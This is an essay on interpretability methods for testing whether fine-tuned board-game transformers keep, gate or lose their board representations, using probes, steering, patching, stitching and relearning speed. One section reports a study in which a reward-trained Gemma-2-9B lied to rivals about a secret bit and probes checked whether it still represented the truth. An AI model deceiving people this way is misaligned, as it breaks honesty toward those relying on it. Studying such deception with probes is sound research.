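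Garg then probed the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 new games. A linear probe for discs labelled "mine" or "yours" reached an accuracy of 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the richest floor and perfect accuracy. With discs labelled black or white, a linear probe reached only 0.74, which is below the floor, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.89, closing 45% of the gap. Knowing who placed each disc explains much of the colour probes' accuracy, but it can't explain the accuracy of the mine-or-yours probe, which must reflect the effects of flips.

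Two older baselines address related worries. One is the control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which the researcher gives the inputs arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns these labels about as well as the real ones, its success may come from memorisation. The other baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture, whose random weights can pass on a lot of information about the input. Li and colleagues' linear probe was about 73% accurate on an untrained network. That is lower than Garg's richest floor, so a probe can beat an untrained network without giving any evidence about flips.

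The floor and the ceiling also change with the data. This matters a great deal after fine-tuning, because a probe's score can fall even when the representation is undamaged. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier data. The variance that a probe explained in one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%.

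Changing the rules of a board game can have a similar effect. If the new game has no flips, knowing who placed each disc is enough to predict the board perfectly. The floor is then 1, so even a perfect probe score on the new games can't show whether the model still computes flips.

### When refitting creates an apparent loss

A refitted probe can also learn the wrong property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the answer the model should give always matches the secret bit, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either one.

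One model, a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu trained by reward, lied to rivals every time. On those conversations, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still there, and the first probe's result did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have been reading a leftover copy of the input.

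In another experiment, Jayabahu kept the weights of a Llama model fixed and changed only the instructions. For each set of instructions, a new probe was trained on cases with allies and tested on cases with rivals. These refitted probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect with allies. Because the weights had not changed, the apparent loss came from refitting the probe.

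The same thing could happen in a board-game model. If few discs flip in the games used for fine-tuning, the player who placed a disc will usually still own it. A probe refitted on these games could learn who placed each disc instead of who owns it, then fail on ordinary Othello and make the model's board representation look damaged. Training the probe on positions where placer and owner differ avoids this. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, formalises a similar check by changing the input so that the feature takes a new value, then testing whether the same probe, without retraining, reads that value correctly.

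### A right probe and a wrong answer

Suppose a probe reads the right answer from a model's activations every time the model gets the question wrong. It seems to follow that the model had the information and discarded it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation R simply equal Z. The model turns R into one score for each answer:

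score for 0 = 0

score for 1 = Z − 2

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always picks answer 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R is right in all of these cases. But Z can also be read exactly from the second score, so the model's scores still contain the information, which is lost only in the final step, when the model picks the answer with the highest score.

Before calling a feature unread, we should look at all of the output probabilities, not only the top answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, a small public language model. On 193 of its errors, a decoder trained on the final activations was 14% accurate, and one trained on the scores for the candidate answers was 18% accurate. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give about 17%, so the comparison was too weak to show whether information had been lost.

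### Steering along the probe direction

Steering tests whether the rest of the network responds to a feature. Researchers add the probe's direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as expected from the feature's meaning.

Suppose we steer the toy network from earlier by raising the hidden value h by 1 on a board where the square is not playable. In the base model, the probability of the move rises from 0.018 to 0.5. In case A, it stays at 0.018 because the readout weight is zero. In cases B and C, h rises from 0 to 1 and the probability again reaches 0.5, because both networks kept the old readout. Steering can therefore identify an unread feature, but it can't tell a dormant feature from a removed one, because the researcher supplies the value that the network in case C can no longer compute.

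Davis and colleagues ran a large steering experiment in chess. Their model had learned from 94 million online games, and its preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time. For each position, they found the square the model was about to choose and subtracted the direction for the piece standing there. If the model used this information, it should have played as though the piece were missing.

Before the edit, the model put 41% of its probability on moves that would still be legal with the piece gone. The edit raised this to 89%. The probe's direction left the model's top choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the effect. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on the unedited 41%, in line with the poor accuracy of probes built on them.

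Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 24 chess models and built opponents that play only legal moves but try to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent chose the moves that made a linear board probe least accurate. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this attack should have been effective. In all 12 models trained on random games, it worked less often than playing random moves.

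Balogh and Jelasity also had more direct evidence. For the models trained on the largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked were legal on the board the probe read. (The paper's text and table caption define this ratio in opposite ways, but only the caption fits the argument.) So the probe's board usually ruled out the illegal move correctly, but the model made it anyway. The changes to the last layer that would improve the board probe were also almost at right angles to those that would improve move prediction. They conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models.

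That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because they probed only the last layer and never edited the board representation. By the last layer, a model may have already used the representation to choose its move, and a copy can remain in the residual stream. Davis and colleagues found that board probes were most accurate at layers seven and eight of twelve. Since a feature can be used in the middle layers but not in the last, a claim that it is unused should specify the layer.

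High probe accuracy doesn't show which layer to test. In Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was informative at layers 0 to 15, but steering had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe's direction can also mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe's direction into smaller features. Removing those that the model also relied on often flipped the output, but removing those that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading and not the model's behaviour.

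A steering experiment can also fail for more than one reason. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to correct Pythia-1.4B's errors by steering towards the right answer, towards a probe's predicted answer, or in a random direction.

| Stage of pretraining | Errors | Corrected with the right answer | Corrected with the probe's answer | Corrected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
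| Step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering the model towards the probe's answer corrected few errors, even though the model responded strongly to steering towards the right answer. Someone who tried only the probe's answer could have concluded that the model didn't respond to this information. Steering also made some right answers wrong, and at the same step it lowered accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%. Counting only corrected errors therefore overstates the benefit of steering.

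### Activation patching and model stitching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with real activations from another run or another model. Unlike steering, it doesn't require the researcher to guess a direction.

In the toy network, we first put the fine-tuned network's h into the base network. In case A, h still encodes whether the square is playable, so the base readout produces the original probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018. In cases B and C, h is 0 and the probability is 0.5 for every board. We then repeat the patch using the fine-tuned network's h from one of the old games. The old game turns on the switch in case B and restores the original probabilities, while case C still gives 0.5. The second patch therefore separates a dormant feature from a removed one, provided we have found an input that turns the feature on.

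The reverse patch puts the base network's h into the fine-tuned network to test its readout. Cases B and C then give 0.5 when the square is playable and 0.0003 when it is not, so their readouts still work. Case A gives 0.018 either way.

Patching only one activation direction can produce a false positive. Suppose a network has two hidden values. The first encodes whether a square is playable, as +1 or −1, but has a readout weight of 0. The second is always 0 but has a readout weight of 4. The network's output therefore doesn't depend on playability. Patching along the direction (1, 1), from a board where the square is playable into one where it is not, adds 1 to both hidden values and raises the output score by 4. The probability of the move rises from 0.5 to 0.982 because the patch changes a value that stays at 0 in normal use. A full patch, which replaces both hidden values with those of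 the source board, leaves the second at 0 and the output unchanged, so any result from patching one direction is worth checking this way.

Patching can also fail because the swapped activations don't fit their surroundings. Davis and colleagues added the activations from six tokens later in a game to the current ones. The share of probability on moves legal on the current board fell from 99.7% to 55%, and the share on moves legal on the later board was only 62%. But they left the current activations in place, so the network received a mixture of two positions, and the result is weak evidence of what a clean replacement would do.

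Model stitching tests whether a feature survives fine-tuning by combining whole layers from the base and fine-tuned models. The lower layers of the fine-tuned model feed the upper layers of the base model, or the reverse. If fine-tuned lower layers and base upper layers together restore the old behaviour, the lower layers still compute the information that the base model's upper layers use to produce it. If the behaviour does not return, the feature may be missing, or the lower layers may encode it in directions that those upper layers don't use.

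To allow for such movement, researchers can train a small linear map between the two halves. But the map may learn part of the task itself, as a flexible probe can. To control for this, they can train the same map on top of untrained lower layers. Only the improvement over this control is evidence that fine-tuning left the feature in place.

### Speed of relearning

The last test trains the feature back. It directly measures the head start that separates a gated feature from a removed one. Let n_tuned be the number of training steps that the fine-tuned model needs to reach some accuracy on the old task, and n_new the number that a model trained from scratch needs. The saving is

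saving = 1 − n_tuned / n_new.

If the fine-tuned model needs 500 steps to learn the task and the new model needs 10,000, the saving is 95%, and the old weights must still hold much of what the task requires. A saving near zero suggests removal. The test doesn't depend on finding the right probe, direction or input, so it can reveal a dormant feature that the other tests miss, but it can't distinguish a gated feature that was unread from one that was dormant.

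A model can relearn a removed feature quickly because it kept related knowledge. For example, a model that has lost its representation of how discs flip in Othello may still represent which squares are neighbours and whose turn it is, which would help it relearn the game faster than a model with random weights. A better comparison is a model pretrained on a game with the same squares and turns but no flips. If the fine-tuned model learns flips no faster than that model, its advantage over the randomly initialised one came from other knowledge.

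A fine-tuned model may relearn the old task only slightly faster than a fresh model even if the feature survives. Long training can leave a network less able to learn anything new, and a learning rate that suits the fresh model may suit the fine-tuned one badly. One check is to teach both models an unrelated task of similar difficulty. If the fine-tuned model is also slow to learn that task, its slow relearning of the old one is weak evidence that the feature was removed.

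The table gives the result that each test should produce when it works as intended.

| Test | Present and used | Unread | Dormant | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Accurate, unless the feature has moved | Accurate, unless the feature has moved | At the floor | At the floor |
| Refitted probe | Above the floor | Above the floor | At the floor | At the floor |
| Steering along the probe direction | Output changes | No change | Output changes if the readout survives | Output changes if the readout survives |
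| Patching or stitching fine-tuned activations into the base model | Old behaviour returns | Old behaviour returns | Returns only with an input that turns the feature on | Never returns |
| Relearning compared with a new model | Nothing to relearn | Much faster | Much faster | About as slow |

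## What happens to the board representation when the rules change?

The closest work on this question for a board-game model uses MetaOthello, the family of Othello variants described earlier. Chawla and colleagues trained small transformers on a mix of ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and one of the variants, then looked for representations of both games' boards inside the network. Their experiments involve no fine-tuning, because the two games were mixed from the start. But they show how one network can hold two sets of rules, which a fine-tuned network would also have to do if it kept the old set.

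### Two rule sets on one board

NoMidFlip differs from Classic only in how a move changes the board, but even a one-disc difference can change which moves are legal next. Suppose black has a disc on A4, white has discs on B4, C4 and D4, and black plays E4. All three white discs flip in Classic, while C4 stays white in NoMidFlip. White can then play F4 in NoMidFlip, trapping D4 and E4 between F4 and C4. In Classic, the row has no white disc left to trap them against.

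DelFlank, in which players move next to their own discs and trapped discs disappear, differs much more from Classic. The last variant, Iago, has the same rules as Classic but a scrambled vocabulary, so the token for one square in Classic stands for a different square in Iago. Iago tests whether the network represents the board separately from the tokens that stand for its squares.

The models had the same design as Othello-GPT. Chawla and colleagues trained the single-game models on 20 million games and the mixed models on 40 million, half from each game. Some variants allow more moves per turn than others, so they scored each model by

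α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the model's distribution, U is a uniform guess over all moves, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A perfect model scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98, and mixing two games cost only about half a percentage point.

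Chawla and colleagues then trained separate linear probes for each game's board in the mixed models and compared the probes' directions. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank it was about 0.67, and for Classic and Iago about 0.03, the same as for unrelated directions.

The Iago figure is misleading, however, because the Classic and Iago probes matched with a similarity of 0.98 after one rotation per layer. The DelFlank probes also rose above 0.90 in most layers. A rotation has a lot of freedom when it aligns only 192 directions (64 squares with three states each) in a 512-dimensional space, and even shuffled probes reached 0.68, but both results are well above that.

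In a further test on Iago, Chawla and colleagues gave the mixed model a Classic game, rotated the activations at one layer using a single rotation shared by all layers, and checked whether the output matched the corresponding Iago moves. The match was almost perfect at layers 1 to 7, compared with an α of −2.9 without the rotation. A frozen Classic probe would therefore have failed on Iago games, even though the network represents both boards the same way up to a rotation.

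Editing the board representation in NoMidFlip or DelFlank with the Classic probe's directions changed the predicted moves nearly as accurately as using the game's own probe. This is expected for NoMidFlip, whose directions are almost the same as Classic's, so the DelFlank result is more informative. But the edits were strong and acted on all eight layers at once, so a direction that only partly matched the right one might have worked.

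### Similar rules: both boards stay available

Many move sequences are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction for such a sequence averages the two games' probabilities for the next move, weighted by how likely each game is. If the games are equally likely and each allows ten moves, nine of them shared, then each shared move should get a probability of 0.1 and each of the other two 0.05. The network can only make this prediction if it tracks where the boards differ.

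In the mixed model, the more often Classic and NoMidFlip gave a square different states, the more their directions for that square differed. The frequency of these differences explained 35% of the variation in similarity between the directions at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical, since neither game ever empties a square. So the network uses most of its board representation for both games and separates them mainly where their board states differ.

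A short path in the middle of the network selects between the games. Chawla and colleagues traced it using a probe for which game was being played, measuring the margin by which its score for the right game exceeded its score for the wrong one. This margin was small through layer 3. The MLP in layer 4 amplified it about fivefold, and the attention module in layer 5 added the largest single increase. Setting the layer-4 MLP's output to zero reduced the margin by 3.97. Layer 5 has eight attention heads, which separately carry information between positions. Zeroing head 5 reduced the margin by 1.77, while zeroing the next strongest head reduced it by only 0.17. The MLP in layer 5 completes the path.

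The layer-4 MLP appears to compute where the rules conflict. Its output along the direction separating the two possible disc colours averaged 2.16 on squares where the games differed and about zero elsewhere.

To test whether this path controls the choice, Chawla and colleagues steered it on sequences that were still legal in both games. Among moves legal in exactly one game, they measured the share of probability that went to Classic's moves. The share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the second-strongest head in layer 5 had no effect.

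Knocking out the whole path slightly lowered the total probability on legal moves, from 0.999 to 0.964. But it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An overall legality score would have barely reflected the loss of the mechanism that distinguishes the two games.

A simpler intervention, which added one "this is NoMidFlip" vector at layer 5, also shifted the predicted moves towards NoMidFlip. It barely changed how well probes could read the NoMidFlip board, even on the squares where the games disagreed. The behaviour changed because the network weighted the two boards differently. If fine-tuning reduced the Classic board's weight to zero in the same way, that board would become an unread feature.

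### Very different rules: one board goes dormant

Sequences that are legal in both Classic and DelFlank almost never come from DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal Classic games up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10 and at most one beyond move 12. A model can therefore treat a longer sequence that is legal in both games as Classic and almost never be wrong.

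The mixed model does so from its early layers. Steering at layer 5, which had switched the model between Classic and NoMidFlip, had essentially no effect on the choice between Classic and DelFlank. Steering at layers 2 and 3 produced about 75% of the possible shift towards DelFlank's moves early in the game, but only about 30% by move 30. Steering at these layers also brought back part of the DelFlank board. The layer-5 probe's accuracy on these sequences rose from about 67% to 77% with steering at layer 2, and to 75.8% with steering at layer 3.

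The DelFlank board is therefore dormant on these sequences, but how dormant is unclear without a baseline for the probe's accuracy. In ordinary Othello, Garg's classifiers reached 62% using only the move number and the position of the square. DelFlank is a different game, but equally simple cues could account for much of the probe's 67%.

Someone who steered only at layer 5 might have concluded that the DelFlank board was gone. A search for a dormant board in a fine-tuned model would also need to cover the early layers, especially if the new rules differ greatly from the old ones.

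### What joint training leaves open

In a mixed model, half of the training games are Classic, so training keeps repairing any damage to the Classic board. Fine-tuning on NoMidFlip alone ends those repairs. It also does not train the network to switch between the games, since only one of them appears in the new data. MetaOthello shows that training can produce a shared board with a small rule-dependent correction, but fine-tuning might instead overwrite the old flipping rule. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures and trained each model once.

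It's also possible that the new game doesn't require a board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a separate model on each of four rule sets. They probed each model for the board, then edited the colour of one disc in two ways. In the first, they steered along a linear probe's directions. In the second, they trained a small network to turn a board into activations, then overwrote the model's activations at one layer with the network's output.

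In the table, a probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing a square's most common state, and 1 is perfect. The editing scores run from −1, where the predicted moves fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one.

| Rules | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the model | Steering | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
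| Move next to own disc, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Move next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Classic moves, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last game, a given square always ends up with the same colour of disc, so a probe gets a perfect score even on an untrained network. The score therefore couldn't show whether a fine-tuned Classic model had kept its old board representation. A failed edit wouldn't prove damage either, because a model trained only on this game can't be edited.

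Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using causal states. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. A model can predict accurately without representing any part of the board that this summary leaves out. However, models sometimes represent more than they need. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied networks that predict walks on a grid under various constraints. The networks encoded the walker's full position and the time in nearly the same way in every variant, although the next step depended on less information. The paper attributes this to attention, which can recover the information easily. For the same reason, a model might keep representing part of the Othello board after a rule change makes that part unnecessary for prediction.

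### A chess model and the missing plus sign

One small, informal project fine-tuned a board-game model, ChessGPT, on changed data. Adam Karvonen had trained this eight-layer transformer on the text of about 16 million chess games, which it reads one character at a time. In this notation, a plus sign after a move means that the move gives check. The opponent's king is under attack, and the opponent must move it, block the attack or capture the attacker. The plus sign is redundant because anyone who knows where the pieces are can see the check.

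Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days studying this model for *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check*. They examined 30 sparse-autoencoder features that had accurately indicated check. When the plus sign was deleted, these features almost never activated, and the model's chance of making a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%.

A team at an Oxford alignment bootcamp then fine-tuned ChessGPT on 10,000 games with every plus sign removed. Yusuf, in *Checking out models*, gives the share of legal moves in check positions:

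| | Plus sign shown | Plus sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 97.9% | 92.2% |

The model also became more consistent. It chose the same move with and without the plus sign 43.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 63.0% afterwards.

Yusuf concludes that fine-tuning forced the model to develop an "alternative pathway" that works out checks from the positions of the pieces. But the team ran no probes, and the base model may already have worked out checks this way but did not use the result when the sign was missing.

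Several findings favour this second explanation. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut games off just before a plus sign, the base model predicted it about 97% of the time. The score for the plus sign is a simple readout of the final activations, so those activations must have distinguished most checks from other moves. Yusuf also tested the base model on 1,000 checkmates, which the notation marks with a hash sign. With both signs removed from the input, the model predicted the hash sign 72.9% of the time, and 99.5% of its mistakes were plus signs. It therefore recognised an attack on the king in about 99.9% of these positions, though it often confused checkmate with check.

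The pretraining data may also explain why the model would ignore this information. Every check in those games was marked with a plus sign or a hash sign, so a move without one was never a check. Deleting the sign gives the model contradictory evidence, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to stop treating a missing sign as evidence that there is no check. The model already had the computation for responding to a check. When Kutasov and Steinberg artificially activated their 30 features in positions without a check, a king move became the model's top prediction. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) found another relevant ChessGPT feature, which picks out moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin.

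The two explanations can partly overlap. The base model computes the check at the end of the attacking move but must use the result at the start of the reply, and fine-tuning might have built a new route between the two points. A linear probe could test this at both points in the base model, on games without plus signs. If the probe detects the check at both, fine-tuning probably changed only the readout. If it detects the check only at the end of the attacking move, fine-tuning probably built a route for information already in the model.

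Removing the "x" that marks captures had a very different result. The base model was 99.1% accurate with the "x" and 89.6% accurate without it. After fine-tuning on 1,000 games without the "x", accuracy was about 44% with or without it, and after 10,000 games it was 49% with it and 45% without. Yusuf suggests that the "x" may matter more because it sits in the middle of a move (Nxe5), while the plus sign comes at the end. But in another of the team's experiments, fine-tuning on games with fake plus signs also lowered accuracy to about 50%. Since different changes led to similar drops, the training set-up may be at fault, which Yusuf also considers possible for the "x". Without probes, we can't tell whether either model lost its board representation.

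### Chess models that never saw a check

Marosi and Antal (2026) show in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that a chess model can learn something new from very little data. The small number of fine-tuning games therefore may not be further evidence for the second explanation, even though 10,000 games are less than a thousandth of ChessGPT's pretraining data.

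Some chess models were trained only on games without a check, about 9% of the games collected. They were then tested at the first check of other games and compared with models trained on all kinds of games.

| | 9.7M parameters, no checks | 9.7M, all games | 163M, no checks | 163M, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on legal replies | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Top-ranked legal reply was the move played | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
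| Right move preferred on both boards of a pair | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The last row comes from pairs of positions in which the same piece has the same two moves. In one position only the first move gets the king out of check, and in the other only the second does. A model that ignored the board would never be right on both. The models that had never seen a check still put about half of their probability on illegal replies, but which of the two moves they rated higher clearly depended on the position.

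They could have learned this from ordinary positions, where a player may not move the king onto an attacked square or move a piece that shields the king. When Marosi and Antal removed the training signal from such positions in a related experiment, their estimate of what the rest of the data taught about answering checks fell by 63%. It fell by 33% and 19% when they removed the signal from two random sets of positions instead.

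They also trained the smallest no-check model on 3,072 examples of one kind and measured the probability it gave to legal replies in two situations: a check by a knight, which no piece can block because knights jump, and a check where blocking was the only legal reply.

| Training examples | Knight checks | Checks that must be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
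| Forced blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Replies to checks of any kind | 0.86 | about 0.62 |
| Ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Knight replies, shuffled between positions | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Training on one kind of reply did not help with the other. If ordinary games had already taught the model a general rule for answering checks, and further training only had to switch it on, training on knight checks should have helped with blocks too. The few thousand examples therefore taught the model specific replies. Each row comes from one training run, and the last column is based on only 92 positions.

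Fine-tuning ChessGPT on games in which every check comes from a knight and is written without a plus sign could test whether it already had a general response to check. If the model could then also block other pieces' checks legally again, that would suggest it did. If only its replies to knight checks improved, that would look more like new learning.

### What relearning speed can show

Marosi and Antal also trained models on ordinary games while leaving out the training signal for replies to checks. These replies stayed in the input, but the models never learned to predict them. After they restored the signal, the most advanced version of each model reached the target level with 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% if the steps that restarted the optimiser are included.

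If we use the lower figures, the saving defined earlier would be more than 99%, even though these models had never learned the skill. A randomly initialised model is therefore a poor comparison.

Part of the saving in tokens was specific to check, rather than a general gain in learning speed. Marosi and Antal tested this by scrambling the labels of the replies to create a new rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real check rule.

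A better comparison is between models that once had the skill of replying legally to checks and models that never did. Marosi and Antal removed the skill from trained models in several ways. One was to continue training without the signal for replies to checks, which resembles fine-tuning on narrower data. When both groups started from the same probability on legal replies, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it.

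Gradient ascent, a removal method that trains a model to make its predictions worse, left the skill especially easy to recover. After 12 steps of further training without any signal for replies to checks, these models again put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. In models that had never learned the skill, that figure changed by less than three percentage points. The additional training did not teach the skill, so it must have been gated, at least in large part.

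The evidence from continued training applies less directly to a changed rule. The games in that training still included checks, so representing a check could still help the models predict later moves. It might not help in a game without checks, just as representing the original way discs flip might not help in a game where they flip differently.

### The missing experiment: Classic first, then NoMidFlip

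No published study appears to have trained a board-game model on one rule set or part of the board, fine-tuned it on another, and probed it before and after, though comparable work exists for restricted grammars. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) trained models to track the state of a Rubik's cube and then to predict the best moves. This changed the goal, as training for reward does, but not the cube's rules. Vafa and colleagues also kept the rules the same when they fine-tuned their Othello models to output the board.

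The experiment would be fairly cheap, because Chawla and colleagues released their models, probes and training games. NoMidFlip is a good second game because its discs still flip, so a model can't read the board directly from the list of moves. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Start with the Classic model and test it on NoMidFlip before any fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune it on NoMidFlip games only, until its α reaches about 0.988, the score of a model trained on NoMidFlip from scratch. Save copies along the way.
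3. Train a second copy for equally long on more Classic games, to measure how much the representation drifts without a rule change.
4. Use the NoMidFlip model trained from scratch as a control that never learned Classic.
5. Compare the models on move sequences that are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

The test in step 1 matters because some of the new behaviour may need no fine-tuning. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model on standard chess and tested it on shuffled starting positions. About 96% of its moves were legal. It matched a strong chess engine's first choice only 23% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary positions. The model received the board as input, so the result concerns only the rule for legal moves. Classic and NoMidFlip have the same rule for legal moves,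 so a Classic model should already play legally in NoMidFlip until the first long line of discs flips.

Probe accuracy should be measured only on squares where the two boards disagree, such as C4 in the example above. The Classic and NoMidFlip boards are so similar that a probe reading the new board could look accurate on the old one when its accuracy is averaged over all 64 squares. On a square where they disagree, such a probe would be wrong every time. A refitted probe trained only on these squares could predict the old board correctly by reading the new board and reversing the answer, so its training data should contain equal numbers of squares where the boards agree and disagree.

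In the mixed model, the Classic and NoMidFlip directions for a square have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so pushing along the Classic direction would also change the NoMidFlip board, which the fine-tuned model needs. An edit should use only the part of the Classic direction at right angles to the NoMidFlip one, which has about 31% of the original length (√(1 − 0.95²)). The control should be an edit along a random direction of the same length.

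The experiment could look for a dormant board by giving the model sequences that are legal only in Classic. It could also add a vector to the model's activations, calculated as their average on Classic-only sequences minus their average on NoMidFlip-only sequences. Given the results of both MetaOthello pairings, this vector seems worth trying at layers 2, 3 and 5.

The four possible outcomes then predict different results:

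| Test | Present and used | Unread | Dormant | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the Classic board on shared sequences | More accurate than on the control | More accurate than on the control | No better than on the control | No better than on the control |
| Editing the Classic value of a disc | NoMidFlip predictions change | No change | No change, if nothing downstream reads it | No change, if nothing downstream reads it |
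| Adding the Classic vector or using Classic-only sequences | Classic board stays readable | Classic board stays readable | Classic board becomes readable again | Classic board stays unreadable |
| Lower layers of the fine-tuned model joined to upper layers of the base model | Classic moves return | Classic moves return | Classic moves return only with a Classic cue | Classic moves do not return |
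| Relearning Classic | Much faster than the control | Much faster than the control | Much faster than the control | About as fast as the control |

The outcome would be "present and used" if a model that now plays NoMidFlip still flipped all three discs in the example, as in Classic, and then corrected C4 in a later layer. Removing the Classic value would then disrupt the correction and damage the model's NoMidFlip play.

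The relearning test compares the fine-tuned model with the NoMidFlip control instead of a new model. If the control took 10,000 steps to learn Classic and the fine-tuned model took 1,000, the old flipping rule would very probably have survived in some form. That tenfold difference would fall within the 5-to-20-fold range that Marosi and Antal found for chess. If the fine-tuned model took 9,500 steps, it would have kept little or nothing specific to Classic.

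Cao and colleagues' legality probes could separately test the trapping rule, which is the same in both games. If the probes stopped working while the NoMidFlip board remained readable, fine-tuning would have disturbed the model's representation of legality without damaging its representation of the board.

The effect of fine-tuning may well differ from square to square. If Othello-GPT computes the board with many local rules, the rules for short lines produce no errors, because Classic and NoMidFlip agree there. Only the rules for the middle of long lines produce errors, so fine-tuning directly pushes only those to change. An average over the whole board could then suggest that the Classic representation had survived, even if the model had lost the part that distinguishes Classic from NoMidFlip.

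## Does training a model to win make it discard the board?

A new goal can change a model's behaviour as much as a new rule. Othello-GPT learned to predict random legal moves, so it had to find every legal move on every turn. If developers then rewarded it only for winning, one good move per turn would be enough. The board and the rules would stay the same, but parts of the board representation might no longer affect the reward.

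### The value-equivalence argument

There is a simple argument that a model trained for long enough to win could end up with a very poor picture of the board. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward for playing move a on board s and playing perfectly from then on. Suppose that some summary of the board, φ(s), is enough to work out these values:

Q(s, a) = f(φ(s), a)

A model that keeps only φ(s) can then play as well as one that keeps the whole board. The two are value-equivalent, meaning they assign the same expected reward to every move, even if the first no longer represents most squares. Perfect play requires even less, since the model only has to identify the best move.

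In an extreme case, a version of Othello could have a button marked "win" that a player can press on the first turn. The best strategy is to press it, so φ(s) can be the same for every board, and a perfect player needs no representation of discs, lines or flips. Even if the model started with an accurate representation of the board, the reward would not favor keeping it.

Real Othello has no such button, and how much a model trained to win could discard depends partly on its opponents. Suppose every position has ten legal moves and a game lasts 60 moves, 30 by each player. There are then 10^60 possible games. A player who always answers a given position in the same way can meet at most 10^30 of them, because only the opponent's moves vary, and needs to know nothing about the rest. If the opponent is just as predictable, there is only one game, and the player can get through it with 30 memorised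 moves. But against varied opponents, 10^30 games are far too many to memorise, so the model has to work out its replies from something like the board.

Playing to win may even require more information about the board than playing legally does. The pretrained models that Vafa and colleagues studied tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. This confusion doesn't hurt predictions of legal moves, but two such boards can have different best moves, because the player with more discs at the end wins. Training a model to win would therefore reward it for telling these boards apart.

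Chess endgame databases are a more realistic example than the button. They cover every position with only a few pieces left, and they allow perfect play without any concept of a fork or a pin. The programs that computed them needed the rules of chess, but the finished tables don't contain those rules. A player has to know the exact position to look it up, so a model that receives only a list of moves would still have to reconstruct the board before it could use such a table. It could, however, lose any understanding of why a move wins.

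### Why unneeded knowledge may survive

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same perfect play, and some of them compute the whole board. The setting that training reaches depends on its starting weights, and fine-tuning starts from a network that already computes the board.

The reward also doesn't remove a feature the model doesn't need. If the output doesn't depend on a feature, small changes to the feature leave the reward unchanged, so the gradient with respect to it is zero. Something else has to remove it, such as updates to weights it shares with other features, or weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Losing the feature is more likely in a small network, which has less spare capacity.

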